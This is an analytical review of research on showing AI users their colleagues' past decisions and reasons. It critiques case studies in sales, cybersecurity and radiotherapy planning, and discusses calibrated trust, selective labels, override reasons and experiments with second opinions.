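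Analysts had ignored Atlas largely because they feared being blamed for its mistakes. The new liability terms addressed that fear directly, so they alone might account for most of the rise. The display may also have eased the fear, since analysts liked the idea of spreading accountability among colleagues, but the published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

The paper's account of events makes it even harder to credit the display. Ehsan and colleagues write that seeing what was and wasn't possible with the data and the model "alone recalibrated their trust in AI", and that the new liability terms brought the analysts "psychological relief". They place both changes before the sessions in which the analysts designed the display. The article in The Gradient, however, mentions no change to liability, training or policy, and reports that engagement "shot through the roof" once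 the team had implemented a version of the display.

Neither company had a comparison group, such as a team that got the new training and liability terms but not the display. An author of the paper also worked on each project. Both the author and the employees who spent months designing the solution had reasons to see the problem as fixed. This possible bias matters more for what users told the researchers about their trust than for the engagement figures, which presumably came from usage logs.

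Kuro and Atlas are both successes, and a company where the display made no difference would have been less likely to become the subject of a case study. The paper's third case, an AI tool that drew on patients' social media posts to help mental health clinicians, counts as neither a success nor a failure. Clinicians wanted to see how their colleagues had used its output, but the tool was a prototype and the researchers only outlined possible changes.

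A proper experiment may have been impractical. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a security operations centre, reports that controlled experiments "were not feasible" because the researchers had worked to earn the analysts' trust and wanted to minimise disruption. That is a fair reason not to assign analysts at random to different versions of a tool, but a company can still make one change at a time. Atlas's owner could have announced the new liability terms, waited a month, and then switched on the display. Engagement during that month would have given a rough idea of the terms' effect.

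### High use of a tool that is usually right

Even if the display caused the whole rise in engagement at Atlas, engagement measures only how many analysts used the tool, not whether they caught its mistakes.

Suppose three teams each consult Atlas on the same 100 cases. Atlas is 92% accurate, so 8 of its recommendations are wrong. Team A checks each case with some skill. Team B accepts every recommendation. Team C knows that Atlas is wrong about 8% of the time and rejects 8 recommendations, but the ones it rejects are correct.

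| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 92) | 90 | 92 | 84 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 8) | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| All recommendations followed (of 100) | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| Cases handled correctly (of 100) | 96 | 92 | 84 |

Every member of all three teams uses Atlas, so engagement is 100%, but Team A follows 2 of the 8 bad recommendations and the other teams follow all 8. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal this difference either, because Teams A and C both follow 92 recommendations. Team C's trust is calibrated overall but not case by case.

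A and B also have close overall scores, 96 and 92, so a company would have to look separately at the 8 bad recommendations, which are the ones that get people fired.

When engagement rises from 2% to 93%, about 46 times as many analysts see Atlas's advice, including its mistakes. If most of them behave like Team B, the company gets many more errors like Julie's. It could still end up with fewer errors overall if analysts working by hand got more than 8 cases in 100 wrong. The paper doesn't report how accurate the analysts were with or without Atlas, or how accurate the sellers were with or without Kuro.

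### The case for better-calibrated trust

Ehsan and colleagues interviewed and surveyed the Atlas analysts and ran workshops with them over those four further months. Beyond the rise in use, they concluded that the display helped analysts understand the organisation better, which "appropriately calibrated their trust" in the AI and their confidence in acting on its recommendations. Analysts also reported that Atlas had become more explainable. The researchers ran follow-up interviews, surveys and workshops at Kuro too.

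This is plausible because an analyst who can read why an experienced colleague kept a port open has a reason to question Atlas when it next recommends closing a similar one. Before the display was added, the colleague might not have shared that explanation. Interviewers could learn a lot about this by asking analysts to go through particular cases.

But the paper includes almost nothing from these interviews and surveys that a reader could check. It has no survey questions or results, and it doesn't quote any analyst on a recommendation they rejected because of the display. It does quote at length the 23 participants in a two-day workshop held at the end of the study. They were engineers, data scientists, designers, and various managers, and none was a firewall analyst. The researchers asked them about the method used to diagnose the problem with Atlas, and they liked that method.

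Self-reports are also weak evidence because someone who follows a wrong recommendation without noticing the error won't mention it in an interview, and will sincerely describe their trust as well judged. The display might have provided better evidence, because it recorded whether analysts had accepted a recommendation and what the outcome was. After five months, the company could have had experts review a sample of these cases and counted how many bad recommendations analysts had accepted.

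### A hospital where everyone already used the AI

The most substantial later deployment began with the opposite problem. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of RadPlan, a commercial AI that proposes radiation doses for cancer patients, at a hospital system with five sites in North America. The 42 participants were doctors, medical physicists, hospital administrators, and dosimetrists, who work out the detailed treatment plans.

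Staff adopted RadPlan widely and without resistance, and planning became 15% faster. After a few months, some of them began to worry about how they were using it. One admitted to accepting its suggestions with "no idea" why it had made them. A dosimetrist who normally prepared three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two because the AI's plan looked "good enough". RadPlan had the high engagement that the owners of Kuro and Atlas wanted, but its users were checking it less and less.

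The researchers therefore added the display to make people stop and think. They chose it partly because of what they call its "proven record of successful real-world adoption" in sales, cybersecurity and finance, but that record looks thin in the five works they cite for it. One is the 2021 interview study, where the tool and the colleagues were fictional, and another is the paper on Kuro and Atlas. A third is a review article by Michael Ridley, and a fourth, by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, is about large language models. The fifth, *Social Transparency in Network Monitoring and Security Systems*, by Soroko, Savino and colleagues, comes from a separate team and a field close to Atlas's. It is about the administrators who keep computer networks safe, who may be reluctant to use AI tools that lack transparency.

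The hospital study has much better interview evidence than the earlier paper. Clinicians described specific ways the display had helped them. It showed them facts unavailable to RadPlan, such as a foreign patient's visa limiting the choice of treatment. One doctor said it stopped them from "taking the AI's word as gospel". Others said that seeing colleagues override the AI made them wonder about their own quick approvals. These accounts are consistent with the display reducing over-reliance.

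One doctor said that in one month the team had caught 23 violations of dose limits that the AI had missed, and the team used its records to argue successfully against a staff cut. This is the closest any of the three deployments came to counting errors. It suggests that people were still checking RadPlan and that the checking mattered, but it doesn't show that the display was responsible. Ehsan and colleagues don't say how many plans the team reviewed, how many violations the team missed, or how many it had caught in a typical month before the display. The staff also had an interest in showing that they were needed to check the AI, although that doesn't make the violations less real.

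The display did not stop people's skills from declining. By the ninth month, several months after its introduction, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. Some participants said the display had sharpened their manual skills, but the evidence is confusing because the paper attributes that remark partly to a physicist, P09, whom it elsewhere quotes as saying "I've unlearned some optimizations I used to know by heart". The two remarks may date from different months, and a person can get better at spotting bad plans while getting worse at making good ones. Ehsan and colleagues accept that the display did not solve the whole problem.

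The hospital had no comparison group either. In an appendix, the researchers propose pilot deployments that would compare teams with and without a broader set of safeguards developed during the study, including regular practice without the AI. The pilots would track skills and decision quality over time. They would need a separate comparison for the display, because its effect would otherwise be hard to separate from that of the other safeguards, as it was from that of the new liability terms at Atlas.

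## What colleagues' past decisions reveal about the AI and about the case

Clinicians learned about both RadPlan and their patients from the hospital's display. Colleagues' overrides helped them judge how far to trust RadPlan. They also learned that a patient's visa limited the choice of treatment, which would have mattered just as much if RadPlan had made perfect use of its own data. A past-case record, which shows what colleagues did with an AI's recommendations in earlier, similar cases, mixes these two kinds of information, often in one entry. It helps to separate them because a few entries are usually poor evidence about an AI's reliability, but one fact about a case can be enough to overturn a recommendation.

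### Judging the AI from three past cases

Suppose a seller sees that three colleagues quoted the pricing tool's figure and only one made the sale. If the seller knew nothing else, how often should they expect the tool's price to lead to a sale?

The usual method starts from a prior, which describes what the seller believed before seeing the entries. A uniform prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the estimated rate is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), which for one success in three is 2/5, or 0.40. But under these assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 0.07 and 0.81, so the tool might be nearly useless or fairly good.

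A company would normally have tested the tool before giving it to sellers. Suppose it got 90 of 100 test cases right. A Beta(90, 10) prior in effect counts these results as 90 earlier successes and 10 earlier failures. The three new cases, one success and two failures, bring the total to 91 successes in 103, so the estimate falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. On these figures, a seller who gives up on the tool because two colleagues lost a sale is overreacting.

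That conclusion assumes that the three deals are the same kind of case as the hundred tests. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that all three colleagues were selling to today's client, and that the tool's price succeeds 30% of the time with about 1 client in 20 and 90% of the time with the rest. One success in three deals is about 16 times as likely if today's client is in the smaller group, so the chance that it is rises from 5% to 46%. The expected success rate with this client falls from 87% to 62%. A seller might therefore reasonably care more about three deals with today's client than about a hundred tests on other clients.

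### One comment that changes the answer

Participants in the 2021 interviews defined crew knowledge as knowledge that builds up over time through hands-on experience and comes mainly from colleagues. One seller's examples were clients' allegiances and internal projects that change how clients spend their budgets. Most participants used the common business term "tribal knowledge", but Ehsan and colleagues replaced "tribal" with "crew" after consulting people whom the word might affect, and checked with participants that the new term meant the same thing.

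A comment might say that today's client has frozen its software budget until July. Suppose the tool's price succeeds 90% of the time in general but only 5% of the time with a client whose budget is frozen. If the seller thinks there is an 80% chance that the comment is true and still applies, the expected success rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.22. The comment lowers the estimate by 68 percentage points, while the three sales results moved it by two. The tool's test record is little help here, because the tool was tested on a normal mix of clients.

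How much the comment should change the estimate depends, though, on the assumed 80% chance that the freeze is still on. If the entry is eight months old and the seller thinks that chance is only 30%, the estimate is about 0.65, and the sensible response is to phone the client. The seller also needs to know whether the tool has already allowed for the freeze, or they may cut a price that it has already cut.

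People often don't know what information a model has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes child-welfare hotline staff who heard things on the phone that were missing from the AI's administrative data. The staff used this information to avoid some of the AI's errors, but in interviews they were unsure which facts the AI already had.

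Holstein and colleagues then tested whether telling people about a model's missing features would help. They asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of 24 houses with the help of a model that lacked some relevant features. Participants learned the true price after each of only the first 12 houses. Prompts about the missing features made people more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but didn't make their predictions more accurate. Among people less experienced at browsing homes, raising general awareness of the gaps during training made predictions worse. Reminders of the specific features the model lacked, shown beside each house, reduced that harm.

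Crew knowledge won't necessarily improve decisions, because knowing that a factor is missing from the model doesn't tell the user how much to adjust for it. A colleague's comment may help more than a bare prompt if it includes what the colleague charged and why. A display could also help by marking which factors in a comment are absent from the model's inputs.

A fact about one case can also become evidence about the AI if it recurs across cases. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which shows clinicians automatic alerts, mostly based on fixed rules, and often asks for a reason when someone overrides one. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that suggested insulin for emergency patients. Clinicians often overrode it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". Researchers investigated and found a logical error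 that made the alert miss certain earlier doses.

### Learning from evidence or trusting by association

The central and peripheral routes to trust can both start from the same entry. A seller takes the central route by reading why a director rejected the tool's price and checking whether the reason applies to today's client, and the peripheral route by noticing that a director rejected the price and doing the same. Ehsan and colleagues list several peripheral shortcuts, including following the majority, authority or people in similar situations, and preferring a person to a machine. They consider such shortcuts indispensable in complicated settings but also a source of error.

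Trusting a tool because trusted colleagues accept its recommendations is sometimes reasonable. A colleague's acceptance is evidence that a recommendation is right to the extent that the colleague would have rejected a wrong one. Suppose 90% of the tool's recommendations are right, and a careful colleague accepts 95% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones. When this colleague accepts a recommendation, the chance that it was right rises from 90% to about 97%. If another colleague accepts 95% of both, the chance stays at 90%, however senior that colleague is. Ten acceptances also count as fewer than ten pieces of evidence if nine people copied the first.

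The 2021 screen showed colleagues' job titles, which are at best a rough guide to how well someone catches the AI's errors. A company could instead calculate and show each person's record of accepting and rejecting recommendations, but few employees would welcome that. Showing colleagues' reasons for their decisions is more practical, since readers can judge a reason without knowing the writer's record.

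### Results that nobody can observe

Jess, the director in the mock-up, rejected the AI's price of $100 and sold below cost. Nobody offered the client the $100 price, so the sale shows that the client would pay the lower price but not that they would have refused the higher one.

This is an instance of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are not observed under one of the possible decisions (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem's formalisation in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, but notes that medical researchers had long studied a similar problem called verification bias. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, a study that counts only those patients can give a wrong estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy.

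A record of colleagues' decisions can make an AI look more accurate than it is when it shows results only for the recommendations they accepted. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Skilled colleagues accept 76 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. The record then shows 76 successes among 80 accepted recommendations, a rate of 95%. A newcomer who reads it and starts accepting everything will be right only 80% of the time. The colleagues rejected most of the tool's errors, and the better they are at catching them, the more the record overstates the tool's accuracy.

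*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the same point in symbols. The goal is to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that outcome Y occurs given the recorded facts X. But observed outcomes yield P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a person made the decision that allowed the outcome to be observed. These probabilities can differ a great deal if people decide well.

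Statistical methods can correct the success rates in such a display, but Holstein and colleagues point out that these methods assume people saw nothing relevant that the model lacked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise treats the problem as worse when the decision maker, such as a judge, has extra information. The best reason for showing colleagues' decisions is that colleagues know things the model doesn't, so the standard correction is least safe where the display is most useful.

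Users can still judge some of the recommendations that colleagues rejected. If a client refused $90, it would almost certainly have refused the AI's $100. If it happily paid $120, $100 was too low. But a sale below the AI's price, like Jess's, doesn't show whether the AI's price would have worked. Neither does a refusal above it, since a client who turned down $120 might still have paid $100. A display could therefore label each entry "AI's price failed", "AI's price was too low" or "AI's price not tested", and leave the last group out of any success rate.

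Experts can also review rejected recommendations afterwards. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 307 medication alerts that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals had overridden. Two assessors read the patients' health records and judged each override against agreed criteria. They found 244 (79%) appropriate. A review like this takes far more work than keeping a log, but it covers cases that are missing from a log of outcomes.

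*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests a less demanding way to train models, which is to learn from human decisions where people are very confident and from observed outcomes elsewhere. Designers of a past-case record could apply the same idea by treating a kind of recommendation as probably wrong if experienced colleagues always reject it. This works only if those colleagues reached that view independently, because a team that had inherited a mistaken rule would be just as consistent.

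### Bad luck and memorable cases

Even when the outcome is known, it can be a poor guide to whether the decision was good. If a well-chosen price has a 70% chance of winning the sale, there is about a 66% chance that at least one of three such prices will be recorded as a failure. Interview participants used the outcome to decide whether to read further, so they might skip a sound argument because the sale was lost.

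One answer is to reveal the outcome only after the reader has seen the reason. Another is to grade decisions by what the person could have known at the time, as the assessors in Saudi Arabia did. They didn't assess whether the patient came to harm, which Alsaidan and colleagues suggest for future research. Both the grades and the outcomes are worth having, because a run of bad outcomes after apparently sensible decisions may mean that the experts' criteria are wrong.

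The cases in the record may also be unrepresentative. The sellers in *Charting The Sociotechnical Gap in XAI* (2023), the paper on Kuro and Atlas, filled their spreadsheet only with recommendations they considered borderline. This helps them share knowledge, since nobody needs advice about an obvious price, but it makes the spreadsheet a bad sample for judging the tool. Suppose a fifth of the recommendations are borderline, and the tool gets 60% of those and 97.5% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but a seller who judged it from the spreadsheet would think it was 60%.

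The story of Julie, the analyst who lost a job after following Atlas, is an extreme example of a memorable case. One more error added to a record of 92 right in 100 should lower the estimated accuracy to about 91%. The analysts gave the story more weight than that, which wasn't necessarily irrational, because they also learned from it how severely the company punished mistakes. But a display that lets users vote for striking entries, as Kuro's sellers did with their "+1" marks, will tend to bring such cases to the top.

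A useful display would therefore keep its examples separate from its statistics. It could show the entries that people found most informative beside an overall success rate calculated from all cases or from a random sample. The overall rate also depends on how the cases are weighted. Alsaidan and colleagues assessed similar numbers of most types of alert, although duplicate drug warnings made up about four-fifths of all overrides. Weighting their results by how often clinicians overrode each type raises the share of appropriate overrides from 79% to about 87%. Their figures for single types are more useful to a clinician, since the share was 95% for egg allergy alerts and only 43% for new drug allergy alerts.

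### Finding a case that is really similar

A seller with three hundred entries needs a way to find the few relevant ones. Software could pick the past cases whose inputs most resemble the current one, such as clients of the same size buying the same product. But if it compares only the model's inputs, it cannot match clients on a factor the model lacks. For example, if a client's budget is frozen and the model has no input for that, the software might return clients of similar size with plenty of money.

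Ehsan and colleagues suggest letting users filter the entries, choose past examples, or define similarity for themselves. The seller could then search for the client's name, or for comments that mention a budget freeze. But the seller could also keep changing the filter until a convenient precedent appears, such as a director who once gave the discount the seller already wanted to give. A display could discourage this by always showing the result of a standard search first, including how many colleagues accepted or rejected the recommendation.

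Narrower filters also leave fewer cases. If a search for the same client, product and season returns three entries with one success, the seller is back to an interval of 0.07 to 0.81, or to relying heavily on the test record. The seller can avoid this by using a broad set of cases to judge the tool's reliability and a narrow set to look for facts about the client, such as a budget freeze, which a single entry is enough to reveal.

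### Old entries and new versions

A colleague's complaint from last spring may concern an error the developers have since fixed. The simplest version label is the model's version number next to the date of each decision, much as Atlas's display showed the date of the last data update.

The label should cover changes to the data that the model receives, which a version number alone won't show. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that malfunctions in hospital decision-support software were common and often lasted a long time. Software upgrades caused some of them, but so did changes in codes and data fields, and faults in other systems that fed into the software. A pricing tool could go wrong in the same way if another department renamed its customer categories, even though the model hadn't changed.

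A company that has kept the inputs could also run the current version of the tool on the old cases. An entry might then read "the tool recommended $100 in March and would now recommend $82". If the colleague had rejected $100 as too high, the reader would see that the complaint may be out of date.

Crew knowledge and evidence about the AI go out of date at different times. A client's budget freeze can continue after the company installs a new model, or end while the old model is still in use. Hiding all entries from before the last update would remove misleading evidence about the AI, but also facts about clients that are still true. It would be better to exclude old entries from the success rate, keep their comments searchable, and ask colleagues to give an expiry date for any fact they expect to change.

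### Getting reasons worth reading

All of this depends on people writing down their reasons, which hospital clinicians in the study by Alsaidan and colleagues usually didn't do. They overrode more than 4.2 million alerts in two and a half years. In 37.7% of cases they chose "no overridden reason selected" from the menu, and in another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. They typed a reason for fewer than 1 override in 200, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

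A sales team might do much better. The hospital software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered for an inpatient, so clinicians had good reason to dismiss the box quickly. They may also have had no readers in mind. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues note in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that other users often can't see the reasons people give. Kuro's sellers contributed readily, but they wrote for colleagues they knew and only about borderline cases. Designers of a display should probably ask for reasons rarely and make sure that someone reads them.

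Users also need to know why colleagues rejected a recommendation, because a count of rejections treats very different reasons alike. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it in 742 of the 1,243 cases where it appeared, but in 283 of those they said they would measure the blood pressure again, which doesn't necessarily mean they thought the alert was wrong. In the 98 free-text comments, some clinicians wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, which is a useful fact about the case. Others disagreed with the recommendation, passed responsibility to another doctor, or complained about the interruption.

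The template that Atlas's analysts agreed on could help by having separate fields for what the AI missed, how the writer knew, and how long the information was likely to remain true. A reviewer could then reject empty entries and check the rest for confidential information before colleagues saw them. Reviewers should be slower to reject reasons they merely disagree with, because the most valuable comment may be one that contradicts what the team believes.

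Summaries create a similar risk. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year, an average of 239 per alert. Liu and colleagues asked two physicians and GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored 4.5 for accuracy, the same as the physicians', and Liu and colleagues detected no invented content in them. GPT-4's summaries scored only 3.4 for completeness, although the physicians' scored lower, at 2.7.

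Current models would probably omit less, but some of the difficulty comes from the task. Summaries usually keep what many people said, which suits the intended readers here, the people who maintain the alerts. But a seller deciding on one price may need a comment that only one colleague made. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 list three to five original comments under each reason, which at least lets readers check the summary. A better instruction for the seller would be to summarise the common reasons and then separately list any fact about today's client, even if only one colleague mentioned it.

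### How to tell whether trust is calibrated

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), research on automation counts trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers therefore typically vary how trustworthy the AI is and measure whether people's reliance changes too. To test a past-case record, they could give one group a good version of a tool and another group a poor one, each with entries from colleagues who had used the same version. The group with the poor version should rely on it less if users learn from the evidence, but the two groups will rely on the tool about equally if users simply trust senior colleagues and those colleagues accepted both versions.

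The test also has to record what each user would have decided alone. If a seller charges the AI's price and the price is right, the AI may have corrected the seller, or the two may have agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that 10 of the 22 studies it reviewed used a pair of measures designed to tell these cases apart. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

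Testing a past-case record would require three decisions on each case: one before any advice, one after the AI's recommendation and model explanation, and one after the colleagues' entries. The change between the second and third decisions would show what the entries added, provided that another group made a third decision without seeing any entries. But asking for a first decision may itself affect the result. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using an AI that was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. People who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice accepted more of its wrong advice than people who saw it immediately. Some participants should therefore decide only once, as they would at work.

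Spillner and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between how much people said they trusted the AI and how often they agreed with it. A questionnaire therefore can't replace the record of decisions, but it is worth including because it can reveal that a user follows a tool despite distrusting it, perhaps for fear of an audit.

The choice of cases can strongly affect a study's results. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions and compared their trust with how well the AI had done on those images. Groups received different introductions to the AI's limitations and different sets of 15 images. The set of images explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. A test of a past-case record should therefore use several sets of cases and several sets of entries, or it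 may only measure the effect of one lucky selection.

Ventura and colleagues found no steady improvement in calibration as people worked through the images. This is weak evidence against learning from past cases, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants had little to learn from. A record that includes outcomes would give users the feedback these participants lacked, and a good test would compare records with and without outcomes.

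Finally, the test needs enough wrong recommendations and suitable participants. With a tool as accurate as Atlas, researchers would need about 625 ordinary cases to include 50 errors. Using a higher proportion of errors would save time, but it may make participants more suspicious than they would be of the real tool. Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used lay people or crowd workers, who would struggle to judge whether a colleague's reason for rejecting last year's price still applies to today's client.

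## Experiments that place other people's judgements beside AI advice

Several randomised experiments have shown people both an AI's advice and other people's judgements on tasks with known right answers. Most of them test a second opinion, which is another person's judgement on the same case the user is deciding. This is simpler than a record of past cases. The other person is usually a stranger who never saw the AI's advice, and the user isn't told the stranger's reasons or how their earlier decisions turned out.

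A stranger who never saw the AI's advice can't have copied it, so their agreement is in one way better evidence than a colleague's logged acceptance. But a seller can't learn from a verdict alone that the client has frozen its budget. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence of how people react when someone agrees or disagrees with an AI, but poor evidence about crew knowledge.

### A stranger's verdict on a film review

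Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They preregistered the main measures and analyses for all three. In the first, 428 people judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reviewer's own star rating. Everyone saw the same AI's verdicts, 15 of which were correct. The researchers deliberately avoided training a very accurate model because they needed enough mistakes to study.

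To collect second opinions, the researchers first had 34 other workers judge the same reviews without the AI. They picked the three workers who agreed with the AI most often (on 77% of reviews, on average), three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least often (30%). A control group saw only the AI's verdict. Each of the other groups also saw the verdict of a worker drawn at random, for every review, from one of these trios.

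People who saw second opinions followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. The table gives the size of each change as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Lu and colleagues report how often each trio agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, and the table's values for the peers' accuracy and the AI's success rate are calculated from those figures.

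| | 77% agreement | 50% agreement | 30% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' own accuracy | 72% | 52% | 42% |
| How often the AI was right when a peer disagreed | 57% | 73% | 74% |
| Fall in over-reliance (d) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Rise in under-reliance (d) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. In the 77% group, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the rise in under-reliance affected more reviews than the fall in over-reliance. Over 20 reviews, the average participant avoided 0.6 more of the AI's mistakes but rejected 0.9 more of its correct verdicts, which lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points.

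The experiment was too small to distinguish a change of that size from zero. With roughly 107 people in each group, the smallest change in accuracy it could reliably detect was, at best, about four points. The result is decent evidence against a large improvement, but it does not rule out a small gain or loss.

Lu and colleagues point out that the effect on accuracy probably depends on how accurate the AI is. If the changes in the 77% group held for other AIs, second opinions would improve decisions when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time and harm them when it was right more often. Few companies would buy an AI that was wrong a third of the time. With an AI as accurate as Atlas, at 92%, accuracy would drop by nearly five points, though that figure is not a reliable prediction because experienced analysts would surely react differently from online workers judging film reviews.

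### Disagreement that carried almost no information

The AI was right on 75% of the reviews overall, and on 73% or 74% of those where a peer from the 50% or 30% trio disagreed with it. These disagreements therefore gave participants almost no evidence that the AI was wrong, but the 30% trio, whose members did worse than chance, caused the largest fall in reliance.

Participants could hardly have known this, since the screen showed them a peer's judgement but not the peer's record. This seems a good argument for showing outcomes, as the 2021 design did, because someone who can see that a colleague's past objections were mostly mistaken has a reason to discount the next one.

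Even when one of the best peers disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right than wrong, so a participant with no opinion of their own should always have followed the AI. Participants could benefit from a disagreement only by rereading the review and working out who was right.

Few participants can have read all 20 reviews. The reviews contained at least 5,600 words, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. Reading them all in that time would have required a speed of about 1,900 words a minute. Lu and colleagues reply that people paid to label data often work this fast, and they accept that the results may not carry over to high-stakes decisions. A seller with a million-dollar deal would presumably read the information about it. The experiment mostly shows how people use a second opinion when they have barely looked at the case.

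In an exploratory analysis of individual reviews, a typical participant in the control group had about an 87% chance of following the AI when it was right. That fell to 67% when a peer from the 77% trio disagreed with the AI. When the AI was wrong, the chance fell from 79% to 55%. Participants were no more likely to follow the AI when a peer agreed with it, and when the AI was wrong they were somewhat less likely to.

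That is odd if people trust an AI because others accept its recommendations, as some participants in the 2021 interviews described. But the peers here were strangers who had never seen the AI, so their agreement with it didn't show whether they trusted it. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have roughly judged the AI's accuracy by how often peers agreed with it overall. Someone who had just seen a peer disagree with the AI on several reviews might then have doubted it on the next one, even if the peer agreed with it there.

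The main tests treated the 8,560 decisions as independent, although each person made 20 of them, and this tends to make results look more certain than they are. The review-by-review analysis helps address this problem because it allowed for differences between people and between reviews, and its results were in the same direction.

Participants who saw the 30% trio's verdicts were also more confident in their correct decisions than the control group was. Their confidence in wrong decisions did not differ significantly. This is mildly encouraging, but they made no more correct decisions than the other groups.

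### Does it matter that the second opinion is human?

The second experiment reused the reviews, the AI and the peers' verdicts with 516 new participants. Some read that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from a second AI, although the verdicts came from the same human peers in both cases. The label made no significant difference to over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. The frequency of disagreement again affected both over-reliance and under-reliance.

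Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than the control group. One saw the 77% trio's verdicts under an AI label, and the other saw the 30% trio's verdicts under a human label. There is no obvious reason why these two combinations in particular should reduce accuracy, and the underlying effect may well be similar in all four groups. But no group did significantly better than the control group, so the two experiments together suggest that bare second opinions are unlikely to improve accuracy with an AI of this quality.

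If the label doesn't matter, a company could get the same effect from a second model without taking up a colleague's time. Lu and colleagues suggest this for situations where no colleague is available, but they warn that a real second model would disagree with the first on different cases than a person would.

We can infer much less from the result about the "who" in the 2021 display, where the other person was a named sales director rather than an anonymous worker. People do care whom they are following, at least in matters of taste. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), a study of music recommendations shown with information about friends' preferences, quotes a participant who was more likely to look into an artist if they knew and trusted the friend. Musical taste has no right answer, so the study can't show whether such trust leads people to make mistakes.

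In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm, where either colleagues or the boss usually consult an AI tool or a senior analyst. The employee picks one of the two sources, and the client dislikes the resulting report. Participants reported more regret when the employee had gone against the usual practice. They also reported more regret when the employee had chosen the AI, though this increase was smaller if using the AI was normal at the firm. Whether the example came from colleagues or the boss made no significant difference, so rank may matter less than one would expect.

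This fits the security analyst's remark in the 2021 interviews that a precedent makes "you" safe. But the participants' choice was already set in the story, so the experiment measured how they felt about a decision, not whether they would have followed the AI.

### Letting people ask for a second opinion

Much of the damage came from peers who disagreed with the AI when it was right, so Lu and colleagues next showed the second opinion only to people who asked for it. They hoped people would ask mostly when the AI looked wrong. In this third experiment, 336 people judged the same reviews. The control group again saw only the AI's verdict, and the others could press a button to see a verdict from either the 77% or the 30% trio.

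About two-thirds of the people who had a button to request a trio's verdict never pressed it. The rest were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. People who asked the 77% trio at least once did so on 51% of the reviews that the AI had got wrong and 47% of those it had got right. For the 30% trio, the figures were 43% and 37%. The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.086).

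The preregistered comparison included all participants, whether or not they had pressed the button. Having the button raised under-reliance (d = 0.12 with the 77% trio and 0.16 with the 30% trio) but had no significant effect on over-reliance or accuracy. Taken alone, this result is worse than that of the first experiment, where over-reliance fell.

The more hopeful result comes from an exploratory analysis of the people who had asked at least once, 31 in one group and 44 in the other. They differed from those who never asked, for example in having less education and less knowledge of programming, so comparing them with the whole control group would have been misleading. The researchers used propensity score matching. They fitted a model to predict a person's group from age, gender, education and similar details, then paired each person who had asked with the control participant whose predicted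 score was closest.

Among the 31 participants who had asked for the 77% trio's verdicts, over-reliance was 47%, against 61% for their matches (p = 0.009). Under-reliance was not significantly higher. Accuracy was 73%, against 69% for their matches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 44 who had asked for the 30% trio's verdicts, over-reliance was also lower, but under-reliance was higher. This group's accuracy was 68%, against 70% for their matches, according to an earlier version of *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2023), in which this is the second experiment.

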